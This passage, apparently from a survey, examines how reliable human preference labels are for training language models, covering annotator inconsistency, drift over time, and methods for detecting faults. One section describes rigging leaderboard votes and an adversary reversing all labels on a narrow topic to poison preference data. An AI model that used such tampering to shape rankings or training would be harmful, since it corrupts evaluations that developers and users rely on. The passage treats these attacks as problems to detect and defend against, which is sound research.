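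Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that some labels reflect neither a mistake nor a stable taste, because annotators sometimes have no opinion or form one on the spot from whatever the question makes salient. One PRISM participant rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on a 100-point scale. The researchers found 44 cases in which someone's ratings of an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points, and attributed 57% of them to the absence of any real preference and 32% to opinions formed on the spot. These shares describe only cases already known to be inconsistent. The cases without a real preference involved generic content, while opinions formed on the spot mostly concerned questions of value, such as whether a celebrity is a good role model.

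In PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, inconsistent annotators were hard to identify in advance because demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little or none of the inconsistency. These annotators also gave lower harm ratings, by 13 points on average, and removing them reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Part of this pattern may come from the scale, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Either way, filtering annotators by consistency also changes whose standards the model learns.

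High agreement can be misleading too, because labels can't reveal a disagreement if annotators never see the response that a minority would prefer. Zhang, Milli and colleagues found that when a language model generated four responses to a prompt, usually none expressed traditional values, and the same was true of values that emphasize security.

### Splits by group and over time

Grouping annotators by age, country or politics can reveal differences that the average hides. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) had 23,404 people in the US and UK compare 28 language models. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. One Mistral model came first among Americans aged 18–34 and tenth among British people aged 55 and over. A model trained mainly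 on young annotators' labels would therefore face distribution shift when older people used it, even if every label was correct.

The question participants are asked also matters. They called 65% of comparisons a tie when judging trust, ethics and safety, but only 10% when judging which model was better overall. A dataset that forces a choice on trust, ethics and safety would probably contain many nearly random labels.

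Small groups can appear to disagree by chance. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) measures how often two groups prefer opposite models in the same pairing. If two groups both prefer the same model 52% of the time and each casts 100 votes, their recorded majorities will favor opposite models more than a third of the time. A difference between groups is convincing only if it is large compared with this sampling error or reappears in new data.

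Splitting the data at random is less useful. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark for advertisements in chatbot replies, compared random halves of its human labels and found a reliability of about 0.97, which shows that the average preference is reproducible. But random halves contain the same biases and about the same share of tampered labels, so they would agree even if both were wrong.

Splitting the data by time can separate a change in the judges from a change in what they judge. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed 1.26 million votes between models that never changed, taken from Chatbot Arena, a public website where people vote on answers from two anonymous models. From May 2023 to August 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17%, and on the same pair of models it rose by 1.7 percentage points a month. It also rose among votes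 from the same network address, so new voters cannot be the whole explanation. But when voters picked a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend in 2024.

On this evidence, old labels that call a response acceptable or unacceptable go out of date faster than old comparisons. Chen and colleagues removed most of the drift by measuring how votes on other unchanged models had moved in the same month, which reduced the average trend from 1.40 to 0.19 points. A developer could do the same by including a fixed set of old pairs in every round of labelling.

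Individuals can change even when the average stays flat. Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate model to each person's choices in each session and found that each person's models matched less closely as the time between sessions grew. Some people had simplified their rules, while others seemed to change at random. A developer might want to follow a considered change of mind and ignore a change caused by fatigue, but the choices alone don't always show which has occurred.

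### Evidence of manipulation

Research on the manipulation of comparison votes has concentrated on public leaderboards. In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025), Min, Pang and colleagues simulated rigging on about 1.7 million past votes. Hundreds of dishonest votes, less than 0.06% of the total, were enough to raise a chosen model's rank. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) also studied the problem offline, and its researchers worked with the Arena team on defences.

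Such a small share would be invisible in an overall agreement rate. It has a large effect on a leaderboard because neighbouring models have similar scores, so a tiny change can reverse their order. Training a model on preferences has no such threshold, and we can't tell from these results how much damage the same share would do there.

A sudden change in rank is weak evidence of an attack. A study by researchers at MIT and IBM, covered in The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns*, found that removing 0.003% of the ratings could change which model came first. On the MT-bench benchmark, it took 2.74%. When a few honest votes decide the winner, chance alone can change the ranking. Comparing voters or annotators with one another gives better evidence, for example if a group of accounts consistently favours one model and everyone else disagrees. But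 a community with unusual tastes could produce the same pattern.

### Checking against a small trusted set

A trusted set is the most direct test for tampering, but a random sample can miss a concentrated attack. Suppose experts relabel 500 random pairs and normally disagree with the recorded label on 10% of them. An adversary has reversed every label on a topic that makes up 1% of the data. The expected disagreement rises to 10.8%, an increase smaller than the sampling error of about 1.4 points. If the experts instead check 50 pairs from that topic, they should disagree with about 45 of them, compared with 5 on an ordinary topic. Sampling each topic separately is therefore better, as is sampling each annotator separately if the dataset records who gave each label.

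For judging whether annotators are careful, repeated labels can be more informative than experts. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) derives lower bounds on the error of both methods. The bound is smaller for repeated labels if a careful annotator repeats their own choice with probability at least

average of 4 · |p − ½| · |pₑ − ½|

where p and pₑ are the probabilities that an annotator and an expert prefer a given response. If both are 60%, this threshold is only 0.04. The expert's own label is then close to a coin toss, so a mismatch says little about the annotator. If both are 100%, the threshold is 1 and the expert is at least as useful. Repeated labels have a serious weakness against an adversary, though, who can be perfectly consistent.

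### Plotting agreement against the margin

If a reward model supplies an estimate of the margin z for each pair, a plot of agreement against z helps to separate close calls from errors. Under the Bradley-Terry model with flip rate η,

agreement = ½ + 2(1 − 2η)² · (σ(z) − ½)²

| Margin z | No flips | 10% flips |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 61% | 57% |
| 2 | 79% | 69% |
| 4 | 96% | 80% |
| 6 | 99.5% | 82% |

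As comparisons get easier, agreement approaches 100% if no labels are flipped but levels off at 82% if 10% of labels are flipped. A model trained on the flipped labels underestimates large margins, which distorts the horizontal axis but does not change the height of the plateau.

The plot cannot distinguish random flips from a stable minority. If 10% of people have exactly the opposite rewards, the formula and the curve are the same as if 10% of labels were flipped at random. Annotator names make the two easy to separate, because a stable minority's opposing labels come from the same people every time. Separate curves for each topic or response length can also reveal uneven flip rates. But high agreement on a topic doesn't rule out tampering, because an adversary may have reversed all of that topic's labels.

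*Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) uses annotator names more systematically by fitting a reward with a shared part and an individual part. In such a model, an annotator's habitual error would appear in the individual part along with their real tastes.

### Why uniform flips are a weak test

Many robustness experiments start with a dataset that the researchers treat as clean, then flip labels at the same rate throughout. This is the mildest of the threats because uniform flips never change which response wins most often. The researchers can also give the exact rate to methods such as rDPO, which developers could rarely do with real data.

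A test can be narrower than its name suggests. Kim and colleagues say their DPO-PRO experiments test shifts in preferences, but they create the shift by mixing each preference with its reverse at the same rate for all pairs. Zhu and colleagues add errors that are more common on close pairs, but the better response still wins most comparisons. Xu and colleagues mention malicious changes as one source of flips, but an adversary need not follow the logistic formula that FA-DPO fits.

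A fuller test would use the same data and methods under several conditions:

- **Uneven errors.** Flips depend on length, topic or wording, at rates estimated from repeated labels. Some arrive in batches, as if one annotator had misread the instructions.
- **An adversary who knows the defence.** The attack controls 1% or 5% of the labels as well as more extreme shares. Methods that claim to resist fake responses should face those too.
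- **A real change of population.** The model trains on one age group, country or period and is tested on another, using people's actual choices.
- **Two threats together.** Flips and tampering occur in both orders, and the test population also differs from the training population.

Researchers should choose each method's settings once, before they know which condition it will face. They should also include unaltered data and the starting model, because a method that barely learns can look robust.

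Accuracy on the test labels cannot by itself detect exaggerated preferences, but if each test pair has several labels, researchers can also check the predicted win rates against the observed ones. The Community Alignment dataset, released by Zhang, Milli and colleagues, has 2,582 prompts with at least ten annotators each. With ten labels, the standard error for an 80% win rate on one pair is about 13 points, which is too imprecise to judge that pair but adequate for an average over hundreds of them.
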